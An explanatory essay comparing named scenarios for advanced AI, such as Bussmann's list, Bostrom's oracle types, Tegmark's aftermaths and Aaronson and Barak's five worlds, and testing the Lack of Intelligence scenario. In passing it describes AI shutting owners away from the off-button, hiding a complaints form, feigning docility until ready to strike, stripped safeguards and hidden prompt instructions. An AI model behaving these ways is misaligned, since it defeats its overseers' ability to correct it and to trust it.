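# Named Scenarios for Advanced AI, from Lack of Intelligence to Coherent Extrapolated Volition

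## The named scenarios and the terms they use

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence often name the ways it might turn out. In one scenario, people build a machine that only answers questions, usually called an oracle. In another, nobody ever works out how to give a machine general intelligence. Each name covers many detailed stories that share one central assumption, so people can argue about that assumption without first agreeing on the year, the country or the company.

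Five of these names (Lack of Intelligence, Personal Assistant AI, Oracle AI, Sandboxed Virtual World AI and Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI) appear in Bart Bussmann's *60+ Possible Futures*, posted on 26 June 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Some of the ideas are older than the post, but it is convenient because it describes all five together, in two or three sentences each.

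### Bussmann's list

Bussmann intended the list to have two uses. Readers can make their expectations explicit by assigning a probability to each future, and they can ask which futures they would like to make more likely. The answers can differ greatly. Someone might think it fairly likely that one government will get AGI first and use it to rule the world, one of the listed scenarios, and still spend a career trying to prevent it.

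He called the list "just a brainstorm" and invited readers to propose missing futures. To be added, a future must not overlap much with an existing entry, and he must subjectively give it at least a 0.01% chance. If all 73 entries had only that minimum chance, their probabilities would total less than 1%, so being listed is hardly evidence that a future is likely.

The comments under the post show how Bussmann applied the conditions. One reader proposed a future in which a small group aligns the first very powerful AI to the group's own interests, conquers the world and then either rules everyone else or wipes them out. Bussmann added conquest and rule as "Powergrab with AI" but left out extermination, because he thought people capable of building such an AI were too unlikely to do it. He asked another reader to cut a very specific story to about three sentences. He also renamed "Moral Realism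 AI" to "Convergent Morality AI" after agreeing that the old name was a misnomer.

With such additions the list has 73 entries in eight groups:

| Group | Entries | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI, because people prevent it | 10 | Successful Treaty: world leaders cap computing power and enforce the cap |
| No AGI, because humanity goes extinct in another way | 3 | Destruction by nature: a meteor or a supervolcano comes first |
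| No AGI, because humanity takes a different path | 4 | Stagnation: people live sustainably and stop inventing much |
| No AGI, because of other factors | 5 | Lack of Intelligence |
| AGI, and humans die | 8 | Terminator AI: war robots turn on all humans and win |
| AGI, humans survive, and life is somewhat normal | 23 | Oracle AI |
| AGI, humans survive but become very different | 11 | The Age of Em: much of the population lives as simulated minds in computers |
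| AGI, humans survive, and the universe gets optimized | 9 | Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI |

That makes 22 futures without AGI, 8 in which AGI comes and humans die, and 43 in which it comes and they survive. It would be a mistake to take these counts for odds. Friendly futures are easier to tell apart than ways of dying, and so they fill more lines. Bussmann himself remarked in the comments that the two groups that end in extinction, 11 entries between them, look the most probable if one takes the Doomsday argument seriously. (That argument starts from the assumption that people alive now are typical of all the humans who will ever live, and concludes that humanity probably does not have an enormous future ahead of it.)

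### The five names

In Lack of Intelligence, AGI is possible in principle, but humans are not clever enough to work out how to build it. They make many narrow AIs, each good at a limited kind of task, but none general enough to start an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which AI builds better AI. Bussmann lists this scenario under "other factors" in the futures without AGI, along with Lack of Resources (AGI would take too much energy and material) and Theoretical Impossibility.

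Three of the other named scenarios belong to the group where people survive and "things are somewhat normal", though that description fits some of them only loosely. In Personal Assistant AI, every human has a superintelligent assistant. Clear constraints and laws bind the assistants, which also keep one another in check. Oracle AI is an aligned AGI that answers questions truthfully and in the sense the questioner intended. Its developers first ask it how people can use it without abusing it, then implement the governance scheme it proposes. In Sandboxed Virtual World AI, people develop AGI inside a completely sealed simulated world with virtual humans, watch what is invented there, and copy whatever technology or culture they like.

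The fifth scenario, Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI, belongs to the group in which "the universe gets optimized". The AGI pursues what people want rather than what they tell it to do, and humanity gets its best possible future. Bussmann adds "whatever that may mean", a fair caveat because most of the difficulty is in defining that future.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that humans can do. A system that could do an office manager's job for a year, including preparing budgets, answering awkward emails and learning unfamiliar software, would be a good candidate. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess.

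People disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it more exactly as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of their abilities. They split cognition into ten areas, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores don't show what current models can do. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. This unevenness matters more for the scenarios than the total does, because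 a high total can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it does not make a machine general either. Hassabis's wording also seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. The objection to the word "general" is reasonable, but it matters less for the scenarios, because an oracle or an assistant needs only to do the thinking that people would otherwise do, and human ability is the right standard for that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more difficult problem. On its reading, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not settle whether an AI qualifies if it performs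 well only when prompted. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is AGI, and so about whether Lack of Intelligence had come true.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans, or large organizations of them, in nearly every field. For example, it could do much better research than a national physics laboratory, negotiate much better than a foreign ministry, and do similarly well at most other work. Being superhuman at one thing is not enough. AGI need not lead to superintelligence. In Bussmann's Bounded Intelligence AI scenario, machines reach a physical limit at an IQ of about 180, so they are very smart and useful but never become godlike.

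An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. A program that buys a traveller's ticket to Lisbon, notices that the flight has been cancelled and rebooks it overnight is much more of an agent than one that only lists flights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between agents and earlier generative AI, in that agents can act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to. Intelligence can exist without agency, at least in theory. Bussmann's entry "Self-Supervised Learning AI" describes an AGI that predicts text, images and video extremely well and never acquires goals of its own.

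Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. Suppose a company tells an AI to reduce customer complaints and the AI hides the complaints form. Complaints fall, but the AI is misaligned because the company wanted happier customers. The definition doesn't specify whose wishes count or whether those wishes are good. In Bussmann's "Bad human actor" scenario, people build an aligned AGI that does what they want, and then the wrong person gets hold of it and destroys humanity.

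Containment means limiting the channels through which an AI can affect the world. In the simplest case, researchers run a program on a computer with no network connection, so that its only output is text on one screen. Engineers use a milder version, called sandboxing, every day. Casper and colleagues include among their research priorities confining agents to controlled environments "so mistakes stay contained". Alignment instead shapes what the AI is trying to do. In principle, either could make up for a failure of the other, because a badly aligned AI does little harm if it really cannot affect the world, and a well-aligned AI does not need to be contained.

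Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. A corrigible cleaning robot stops when its owner presses the off-button, even if the floor is still dirty. An incorrigible one may be trying to do exactly the job it was built for, but it keeps its owner away from the button because it can't finish the floor once it is off. In Bussmann's Transparent Corrigible AI, people need many attempts and many presses of the off-button before the machine stops producing plans to kill everyone, and hundreds of further rounds before they have one they are very happy with. Because the machine is corrigible, they don't have to get its goals right the first time. Interruptibility, one of the ten principles that Casper and colleagues give for managing the risks of today's agents, is a related but more modest property that lets the operator halt a system in the middle of its work.

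The last two terms describe how power is distributed in a world with advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could solve coordination problems, such as arms races that independent states cannot escape. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours, so nothing outside it could correct it. By contrast, when a single country ruins its economy, others overtake it, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from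 Earth would eventually form a singleton, good or bad.

A multipolar world has several powerful AIs or AI-equipped groups, none stronger than all the others together. Four companies that each had an AGI would form a multipolar world if any three could restrain the fourth. Bussmann's example is Multipolar Cohabition (his spelling), in which humans, robots, cyborgs and virtual humans trade with one another and respect property rights.

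The number of machines alone does not determine whether a world is a singleton or multipolar. According to Bostrom, a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, and could arise without a ruler, from a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. In Personal Assistant AI, billions of superintelligent machines keep each other in check under common laws. This world is arguably a singleton if those checks coordinate the whole world, but multipolar if they only stop any one assistant from becoming too strong. The entry is too short to establish which is the case.

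### Four questions for any scenario

With these terms a reader can take any of the scenarios apart by asking four things. How capable is the AI? What may it do? Who directs it? And what happens if one of the scenario's assumptions is false? For the five names, the descriptions in the list give these answers to the first three:

| Scenario | How capable is the AI? | What may it do? | Who directs it? |
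| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of Intelligence | Narrow only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Personal Assistant AI | Superintelligent | Assist its owner, within constraints and laws | Presumably each owner |
| Oracle AI | AGI, perhaps more | Answer questions | Whoever asks, starting with the developers |
| Sandboxed Virtual World AI | AGI | Develop inside the simulation; no action outside it | Not stated; people outside choose what to copy |
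| Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI | AGI, and by its group able to optimize the universe | Whatever serves what people want | Nobody by command; it works from humanity's wishes |

The entries leave out important details. The oracle entry, for example, fits both a system about as clever as a good professor and one far beyond any human, and this difference greatly affects how far questioners could check its answers.

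The list answers the fourth question only indirectly, through entries that differ in a single assumption. Bussmann describes two futures in which many AGIs compete for resources and sometimes cooperate. In Caring Competing AIs, some of the AGIs care whether humanity survives, and it lasts as long as the balance of power favours them. In Multiple Competing AIs, the AGIs mostly ignore people and eventually leave too few resources for humans to live on. In both Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI and Value Lock-in AI, the machine serves human values, but in Value Lock-in AI these are the values of 2027. People later find out that they were not very good in 2027, and by then nobody can stop the machine.

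## How AI scenarios are classified

Bussmann sorted his scenarios by whether anyone builds AGI and, if so, what happens to people. Other writers sort scenarios by what the AI does, who ends up in charge, or what people are trying to build.

In a good classification, the categories are exclusive (nothing belongs to two of them), exhaustive (everything belongs to one of them), and based on the same question. A library that sorts its members into under 18, 18 to 64, and 65 and over meets all three conditions. Sorting them into children, cyclists and Norwegians meets none, because the categories mix age, activity and nationality, a Norwegian child who cycles belongs to all three, and a Spanish adult who doesn't cycle belongs to none. That sorting could still be useful, for example in planning bicycle parking, but the sum of its categories can't be relied on to give the number of members.

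### Types of machine

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorts advanced AI systems by what they do. Katja Grace summarises his four types in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign has a standing mandate to act in the world without waiting for requests, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. A tool differs from the other three mainly in not being directed at goals.

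Despite their grand names, these categories include ordinary systems. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle, and one member of the reading group suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job and no plans to take over the world would be a sovereign. Any human would also be a sovereign if humans were artificial.

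Grace also found two questions that separate the types. One is how far the AI acts on a set of preferences, which she calls goal-directedness, and the other is how much continuing say people have in what it does, or oversight. Genies and sovereigns both have goals, but genies have a lot of oversight and sovereigns have little. Tools fall in two places on her grid. They usually have a lot of oversight, because a person is using them, but Grace can also imagine an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular science books without supervision or goals. Oracles are even harder to place, since an oracle without goals is a kind of tool and a tightly constrained oracle with goals is a kind of genie. Bostrom's types therefore overlap, and he himself thought they differ less than they seem to.

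Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), one of the earliest writers on AI risk, drew up a similar list in Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*. The list includes oracles, "task-directed AGI" (Bostrom's genies), and "autonomous AGI", which is meant to neither need nor accept further direction. It also includes AI that never modifies or improves itself and whose component algorithms people fully understand. This last class is defined by how the AI works and how well people understand it, so an AI in this class could also be an oracle. Yudkowsky openly mixed his criteria. He wanted classes that matter for strategy, and a type of AI could get its own class because it can do different things, because people could build it only in certain circumstances, or because they would want it only under certain assumptions.

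### Types of world

A list of machines leaves out what happens to everyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) has twelve "aftermaths", and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, describes each in a sentence or two. The main difference between them is who ends up in charge:

| Who is in charge | Tegmark's aftermaths |
| --- | --- |
| A superintelligence, or several | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Gatekeeper, Zookeeper, Conquerors, Descendants |
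| Humans, who keep a superintelligence confined | Enslaved God |
| Nobody in particular | Libertarian Utopia, Egalitarian Utopia |
| Humans, without a superintelligence | 1984 (a surveillance state bans the research), Reversion (people give up modern technology) |
| Nobody, because humans die out first | Self-destruction |

The table's rows group scenarios by who has control, but scenarios in the same row still differ. An AI is in charge in both Benevolent Dictator and Protector God, but in Protector God it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. People own property in one of the two utopias and have abolished it in the other. Machines replace humans in both Conquerors and Descendants, but in Descendants the departing humans feel like proud parents.

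*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports on a public questionnaire that accompanied the book and had 14,866 respondents at the time. The questionnaire asked people separately whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, what a future civilization should strive for, and which of the twelve aftermaths was their favourite. Separating these questions was sensible, because someone who wants humans in control could still choose between Enslaved God, 1984 and Reversion, which would be very different to live in.

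Lack of Intelligence doesn't fit any of the twelve scenarios, at least as Conn describes them, because none has people keep trying to build superintelligence and fail. In 1984 a state forbids it, in Reversion people reject technology, and in Self-destruction they die before they can build it.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023), classifies scenarios first by capability and then by outcome. If AI progress stalls fairly soon, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, the scenarios are divided by whether civilization recognizably continues, with one good world and one bad world in each case.

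In AI-Fizzle, AI turns out a bit like nuclear power, with most of its potential still unrealized decades later. Aaronson and Barak suggest that the cost of data and computation might rise so steeply with each gain in reliability that humans remain the better choice for most jobs. In Futurama, AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did, people use it as a tool, and life gets better overall. AI-Dystopia rests on similar technical assumptions, but AI is used for surveillance and benefits a tiny elite. It also removes an old protection against tyranny, the ability of the people who carry out orders to refuse.

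Civilization as we know it ends in the other two worlds, where AIs no longer need human data or human-provided hardware to get stronger. In Singularia, the AIs treat people the way benevolent gods might. In Paperclipalypse, the AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humans go extinct.

Aaronson and Barak modelled their scenarios on a 1995 essay in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each matching a different answer to open mathematical questions about which problems are hard for computers. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another, and we have always lived in one of them without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak say that the future, by contrast, could be a mixture of their scenarios or something that none of them describes, and that humanity could move from one to another. Paperclipalypse might even look like Futurama for years, if the AIs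 pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike, and people could not tell from the AIs' behaviour which world they were in.

Sorting by outcome raises a different problem, because it depends on what people value as well as on what happens. Aaronson and Barak concede that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world in which we all become cyborgs would fit, Aaronson named it "Cyborgia" and said he thought it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, cared only whether future beings of some kind lead interesting and joyful lives. If AIs wiped out humanity and then lived happily ever after, Grosof would call the result Singularia, although the original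 definitions would make it Paperclipalypse.

The branching questions are still useful for locating disagreements. One commenter noticed that part of the alignment field worries about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia, while another part worries about Paperclipalypse replacing Singularia. Neither group expects AI to fizzle, but they assume different answers to whether civilization will recognizably continue. They would do better to debate that question, since the answer changes what they should recommend. Aaronson and Barak think that regulation in Futurama should mostly spread access to AI and stop power from concentrating, but that if Paperclipalypse is coming, anything short of a worldwide ban enforced by armies might be futile.

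*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. It considers whether outcomes are good or bad only afterwards, and a scenario can end in more than one way. In The Plateau, for example, companies run short of high-quality data and progress slows. In one ending, "A Bright Winter", people have time to adapt to cheap and widely available AI. In the other, "Decentralised Mayhem", the slowdown gives way to a breakthrough, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and hackers use the modified model. The chart separates a scenario's starting assumptions from its outcome, but it can't settle borderline cases because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, the axes are imprecise and the placements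 approximate.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, sorts what people are hoping for. He describes four visions of success:

- helper AIs that do specifically what humans want
- autonomous AIs that do whatever they think best
- human brains that people have enhanced or merged with AI
- a world that doesn't build transformative AI at all

Failures are not included because nobody works towards them. Byrnes admits that helpers and autonomous AIs lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. At one end is a servant that does whatever wins immediate approval. Somewhere in the middle is an AI that, like a parent, listens to people but overrules them for their own good. At the far end is an AI that could manage well without ever meeting a human. The overlap matters little here because people can work towards two visions at once. For example, someone might want helper AIs to police dangerous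 AIs while scientists learn how to enhance brains.

### Five names for different things

The five names from *60+ Possible Futures* also refer to different kinds of things. Lack of Intelligence is a claim about what humans are able to build. Oracle AI and Personal Assistant AI are ways of using an AI. Sandboxed Virtual World AI is mainly about where the AI runs, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI is about the AI's goal.

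A single project could therefore match four of the names. Researchers might develop an AGI inside a sealed simulation, use it as an oracle, ask it what humanity would want after careful reflection, and then give every person an assistant that acts on the answer. Lack of Intelligence could describe the eighty years before the project succeeded, but only without Bussmann's condition that humanity never succeeds.

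Bussmann asks readers to assign "probability mass" to the entries, which suggests that they have 100% to share out among them. One commenter, who rated sixteen entries, called Lack of Intelligence "very likely" and Personal Assistant AI "close to 100% certain". Those two ratings add up to more than 100%, so they are consistent only if both scenarios can happen.

Bussmann defines Lack of Intelligence as a future in which humanity never develops AGI, and Personal Assistant AI as one in which everyone has a superintelligent assistant. A superintelligence is at least an AGI, so the two futures exclude each other and their probabilities can total at most 100%. If "very likely" means 80% and "close to 100%" means 97%, their probabilities total 177%.

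Lack of Intelligence and Personal Assistant AI can't both come true, so it is inconsistent to give the first a probability of 80% and the second 97%. Someone with these beliefs should consider £80 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if Lack of Intelligence comes true, and £97 a fair price for one that pays £100 if Personal Assistant AI does. They would spend £177 on the pair and lose at least £77, since at most one ticket can pay out. Probabilities of 60% and 90% are also inconsistent, because they add up to 150%. Anyone who is 97% sure of Personal Assistant AI has only 3% left to divide between Lack of Intelligence and every other future without such assistants.

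If "likely" means 60% and "borderline certain" means 95%, the commenter's sixteen ratings add up to 1,197%.

The commenter went on to explain that they expected a very slow take-off, in which a lack of intelligence hampers AGI, countless corrections and sandboxing slow it down further, and weaker AI is everywhere in the meantime. They doubted that there would ever be a day when everyone agreed that AGI had arrived. In this account, Lack of Intelligence slows progress but doesn't block it permanently, and the entries are features that can occur together in one future.

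Features can overlap, so their probabilities may add up to any amount. Take "human limits delay AGI by decades" as one feature and "nearly everyone eventually has a very capable AI assistant" as the other. The same 80% and 97% then fit together easily:

| | Nearly everyone gets an assistant | Many people never do | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human limits delay AGI by decades | 78% | 2% | 80% |
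| They do not | 19% | 1% | 20% |
| Total | 97% | 3% | 100% |

The four middle cells are mutually exclusive and total 100%, as they should. The 78% is only an example, because any value from 77% to 80% would fit these row and column totals.

 In Bussmann's version of the two entries the top left cell has to be zero, which is why the numbers broke down.

Two scenarios that seem to conflict can both be likely if they apply to different dates. Someone can be 80% sure that nobody will know how to build AGI in 2060 and 97% sure that everyone will have a superintelligent assistant by 2200, because the assistants could arrive after 2060.

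Both repairs require changing an entry, either by removing "never" from Lack of Intelligence or by removing "superintelligent" from Personal Assistant AI. Bussmann's rule against substantial overlap suggests that he thought of his futures as alternatives, but the commenter had some reason to read them otherwise. The list also includes Slow take-off AI, in which AGI develops gradually over decades or centuries. This entry describes the speed of development, so it could be combined with an oracle, assistants or almost anything else on the list.

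Another commenter wanted to treat the future as a hybrid of many entries. Saying that the future will be 30% Personal Assistant AI describes how closely it will resemble that entry, which might be a good description but gives no clear way to settle a bet.

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo 2020) treats the entries in its list as features from the start. The list covers developments that might come before advanced AGI, such as much cheaper computing or a global catastrophe. Readers give each a probability between 0 and 1, and a button uses these to generate a random future. The button doesn't account for correlations. If the commenter's two exclusive entries were on the list at 80% and 97%, about 78% of the generated futures would contain both (0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776), and the user would have to remove the contradictions by hand. Kokotajlo's partial remedy is to enter probabilities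 for only the next five years, generate those years, revise the probabilities based on what happened in them, and repeat. Generating futures is also a good way to check the probabilities. Kokotajlo once decided that his own were too high because the futures that came out were too crazy.

### Designs and end states

Two people can also give very different odds for the same name because one takes it to mean a design and the other an end state. A design is what people build and how they use it, whether or not it works as intended. An end state is the lasting condition of the world, including whether the design worked.

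Bostrom's oracle is a type of system design. In Grace's summary, it might be useful even if its goals don't match ours, and people might misuse it even if it works perfectly. Bussmann's Oracle AI is an end state, or close to one, because its definition includes alignment and a governance scheme that people adopt. That definition excludes the misaligned oracles that Bostrom treats as a problem.

A design can be much more likely than an end state that depends on it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the first AGI is an oracle, a 50% chance that such an oracle is aligned, and a 40% chance that people then adopt a governance scheme that works. The design has a probability of 30%, and the end state has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%. Someone who says 30% and someone who says 6% may agree on all three chances, because the first could be estimating the design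 and the second the end state.

In Bussmann's list, the missing 24% falls under other entries. For example, an aligned oracle that ends in disaster in the wrong hands counts as "Bad human actor". An attempt to build Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI could also lead to a different scenario. One commenter suggested that a failed or naive attempt might settle on religion, and Bussmann added the result as a separate entry, Pious AI, in which the AGI adopts a major religion and devotes vast amounts of thought to theology and prayer.

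This is a problem for Bussmann's other intended use of the list, as a set of futures to aim for. By definition, Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI gives humanity its best possible future, but people can choose only what to build. To decide between an oracle and a machine that acts on humanity's wishes, they need to know how often each would fail, and in what way, and Bussmann's two entries describe only the successes. Tegmark's Enslaved God is more helpful. In that scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, and whether this goes well depends on the humans in control.

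### What the lists are for

Most of these writers never promised a proper classification. Aaronson and Barak say they won't try to be exhaustive and will concentrate on extreme cases, and they give no probabilities. Kokotajlo calls his list "a brainstorm, not a taxonomy". A list that fails every test of a good classification can still introduce readers to a future they hadn't considered. One commenter recommended Bussmann's post for this reason, as an exercise for people who are nearly certain of a single scenario.

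*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods for thinking about the future of AI, supports this defence. It finds no method that reliably predicts that future. The methods can widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer things surprise them, and give them a common language for discussing which futures to seek or avoid.

Each method has its own bias. Novels and films are the most imaginative, but they have to entertain, and they tend to feature robots with bodies rather than algorithms without them. Experts who write from within one discipline argue carefully but predict badly (Avin's examples include both *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*). Surveys show what people believe but not why, and all the respondents could be wrong in the same way. Groups drawn from several fields get a more rounded view, but they risk groupthink, and a topic that is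 too broad becomes unmanageable. Measurements of past progress may be solid, but extrapolating from them is misleading when progress jumps suddenly. Avin thinks people make too little use of realistic role-play, in which experts and others act out a scenario together, and this conclusion led to an exercise called Intelligence Rising.

Avin would judge stories about AI as a collection rather than one by one, asking whether a few of them dominate people's thinking without good reason. The worry is what the biologist Drew Endy called "the half pipe of doom", in which attention goes to utopia and catastrophe and little goes to the outcomes between them. Bussmann's list does well by this standard because its largest group covers scenarios in which people live with AGI and life stays somewhat normal. Aaronson and Barak chose extremes on purpose, though two of their scenarios, AI-Fizzle and Futurama,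 are hardly extreme for this subject.

So the defence works for lists used to stretch the imagination but not for lists used to state odds, and Bussmann invites both uses. For odds, it is safer to ask one question at a time, with a date attached, such as whether anyone will have built AGI by 2050 and, if so, whether the most capable systems will mostly answer questions or mostly act. Someone who says 70% to the first, and 40% to answering questions if AGI does arrive, has committed to 28% for a world of oracles, 42% for a world of agents and 30% for no AGI by 2050. These add up to 100%, and the 30% covers Lack of Intelligence along with treaties, wars, stagnation and every other reason AGI might not have arrived.

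## Lack of Intelligence and other scenarios in which AI stops short

*60+ Possible Futures* defines Lack of Intelligence as the scenario in which AGI is possible but too hard for humans to design. This is only one of many reasons AGI could still not exist in 2050, most of which have nothing to do with human intelligence.

To separate this scenario from its neighbours, suppose that someone finds a complete and correct blueprint for an AGI in an attic. How much the discovery matters depends on what was holding AI back:

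| Scenario | Does anyone build AGI? | What limits AI | What the blueprint would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of Intelligence | Never | Nobody can work out the design | Everything, because only the design was missing |
| Lack of Resources | Never | AGI would take too much energy and material | Nothing |
| Theoretical Impossibility | Never | Machines cannot have general intelligence | No such blueprint could exist |
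| Successful Treaty, Surveillance, Regulation | Not while the rules hold | Laws forbid AGI or make AI unprofitable | Little, unless someone breaks the rules |
| Slow take-off AI | Yes, over decades or centuries | Only the pace | AGI would arrive sooner |
| Bounded Intelligence AI | Yes | Intelligence has a physical limit, at an IQ of about 180 | Nothing, because people already have AGI |

AI-Fizzle, the stalled world that Aaronson and Barak describe, could turn out to be almost any of these.

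Lack of Intelligence and Lack of Resources are hard to separate. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to use much power. Someone who expects Lack of Resources must therefore believe that nobody will find a design nearly as efficient as the brain, which is partly a claim about human ingenuity. If a cleverer species could run an AGI on a laptop, but the best human design would need every power station on Earth, then humans would lack the resources only because they weren't clever enough to find a better design.

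The word "never" also makes the scenario impossible to confirm. However many decades of failure go by, someone could still succeed the following year.

### The argument in four claims

Anyone who expects Lack of Intelligence has to accept something like the following:

1. The problem that remains between today's AI and AGI is very hard.
2. The human ability to solve such problems is more or less fixed.
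3. Search (trying many designs and keeping the best) and scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power) won't produce AGI unless somebody understands how to build it.
4. Narrow AI can't supply the ability that people lack.

All four claims have to be true, because any false one would leave a way to reach AGI. If each has a 60% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 13%. But they aren't independent, because a problem too hard for any human to solve is also more likely to be too hard for a search to solve. This dependence raises the combined chance, but not above the chance of the least likely claim.

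### Hard problems and human limits

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a fairly broad consensus that the current way of building AI won't reach AGI without additions. Developers train a large neural network to predict human-made data, improve it with further training, and then freeze it. Such a model doesn't keep learning from experience, has a limited working memory, and makes unreliable decisions when its surroundings react to what it does. As an example of the first problem, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Some faults may be more fundamental. For instance, a good predictor may be inherently vulnerable to instructions that an attacker hides in its input.

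This long list of missing parts doesn't show that people can't make them. Genewein and colleagues note that all the deeper faults have become less severe with newer models. Test scores have also risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although the research group Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between.

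High scores may show only that AI has mastered what humans have already worked out and can check. AI might never invent ideas that its training data didn't contain, a possible limit that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Their example is a model trained only on science from before Newton. They think it would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But no single person in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity either. AGI has to match human ability, not three centuries of collective science, so the example is better evidence for a limit somewhere above AGI than for one below it.

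Human ability, meanwhile, is fixed only in the sense that brains change little in a century. Research organisations can still add to the ability they have by hiring. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. That growth can't last, because within sixteen years a company that started with 5,000 employees and grew by a factor of 2.5 every year would need more people than there are on Earth.

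Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If research keeps getting harder and there are no more researchers to add, progress slows.

AI progress needn't stop, however. In a standard economic model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, progress depends on the amount of research and on how far AI has already advanced. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed, and each doubling of AI's efficiency halves the improvement they can make in a year. If the first tenfold gain takes ten years, the next takes a thousand years. People during that time might well conclude that they weren't intelligent enough to advance AI further, but they would technically be in a very slow take-off. The Lack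 of Intelligence scenario requires an absolute barrier, and evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that one exists.

### Search and scaling

Producing intelligence does not strictly require understanding it, since evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding. AI developers have also relied on scale to a surprising degree. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of computation used to train a model. This gain has looked nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026.

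Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Most of the algorithmic gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, which also counts against the idea that AGI depends on a genius.

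There are good reasons to doubt that scaling can do everything. Even strong chess engines don't search every possible game, but rely on built-in or learned assumptions about which moves are worth considering. Assumptions like these can make an AI efficient at first but limit it later. At that point more computing power alone won't help, and someone needs a better idea.

Better ideas may also be useless without more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. In that case, anything that stopped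 the construction of data centres would eventually stop AI progress too. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

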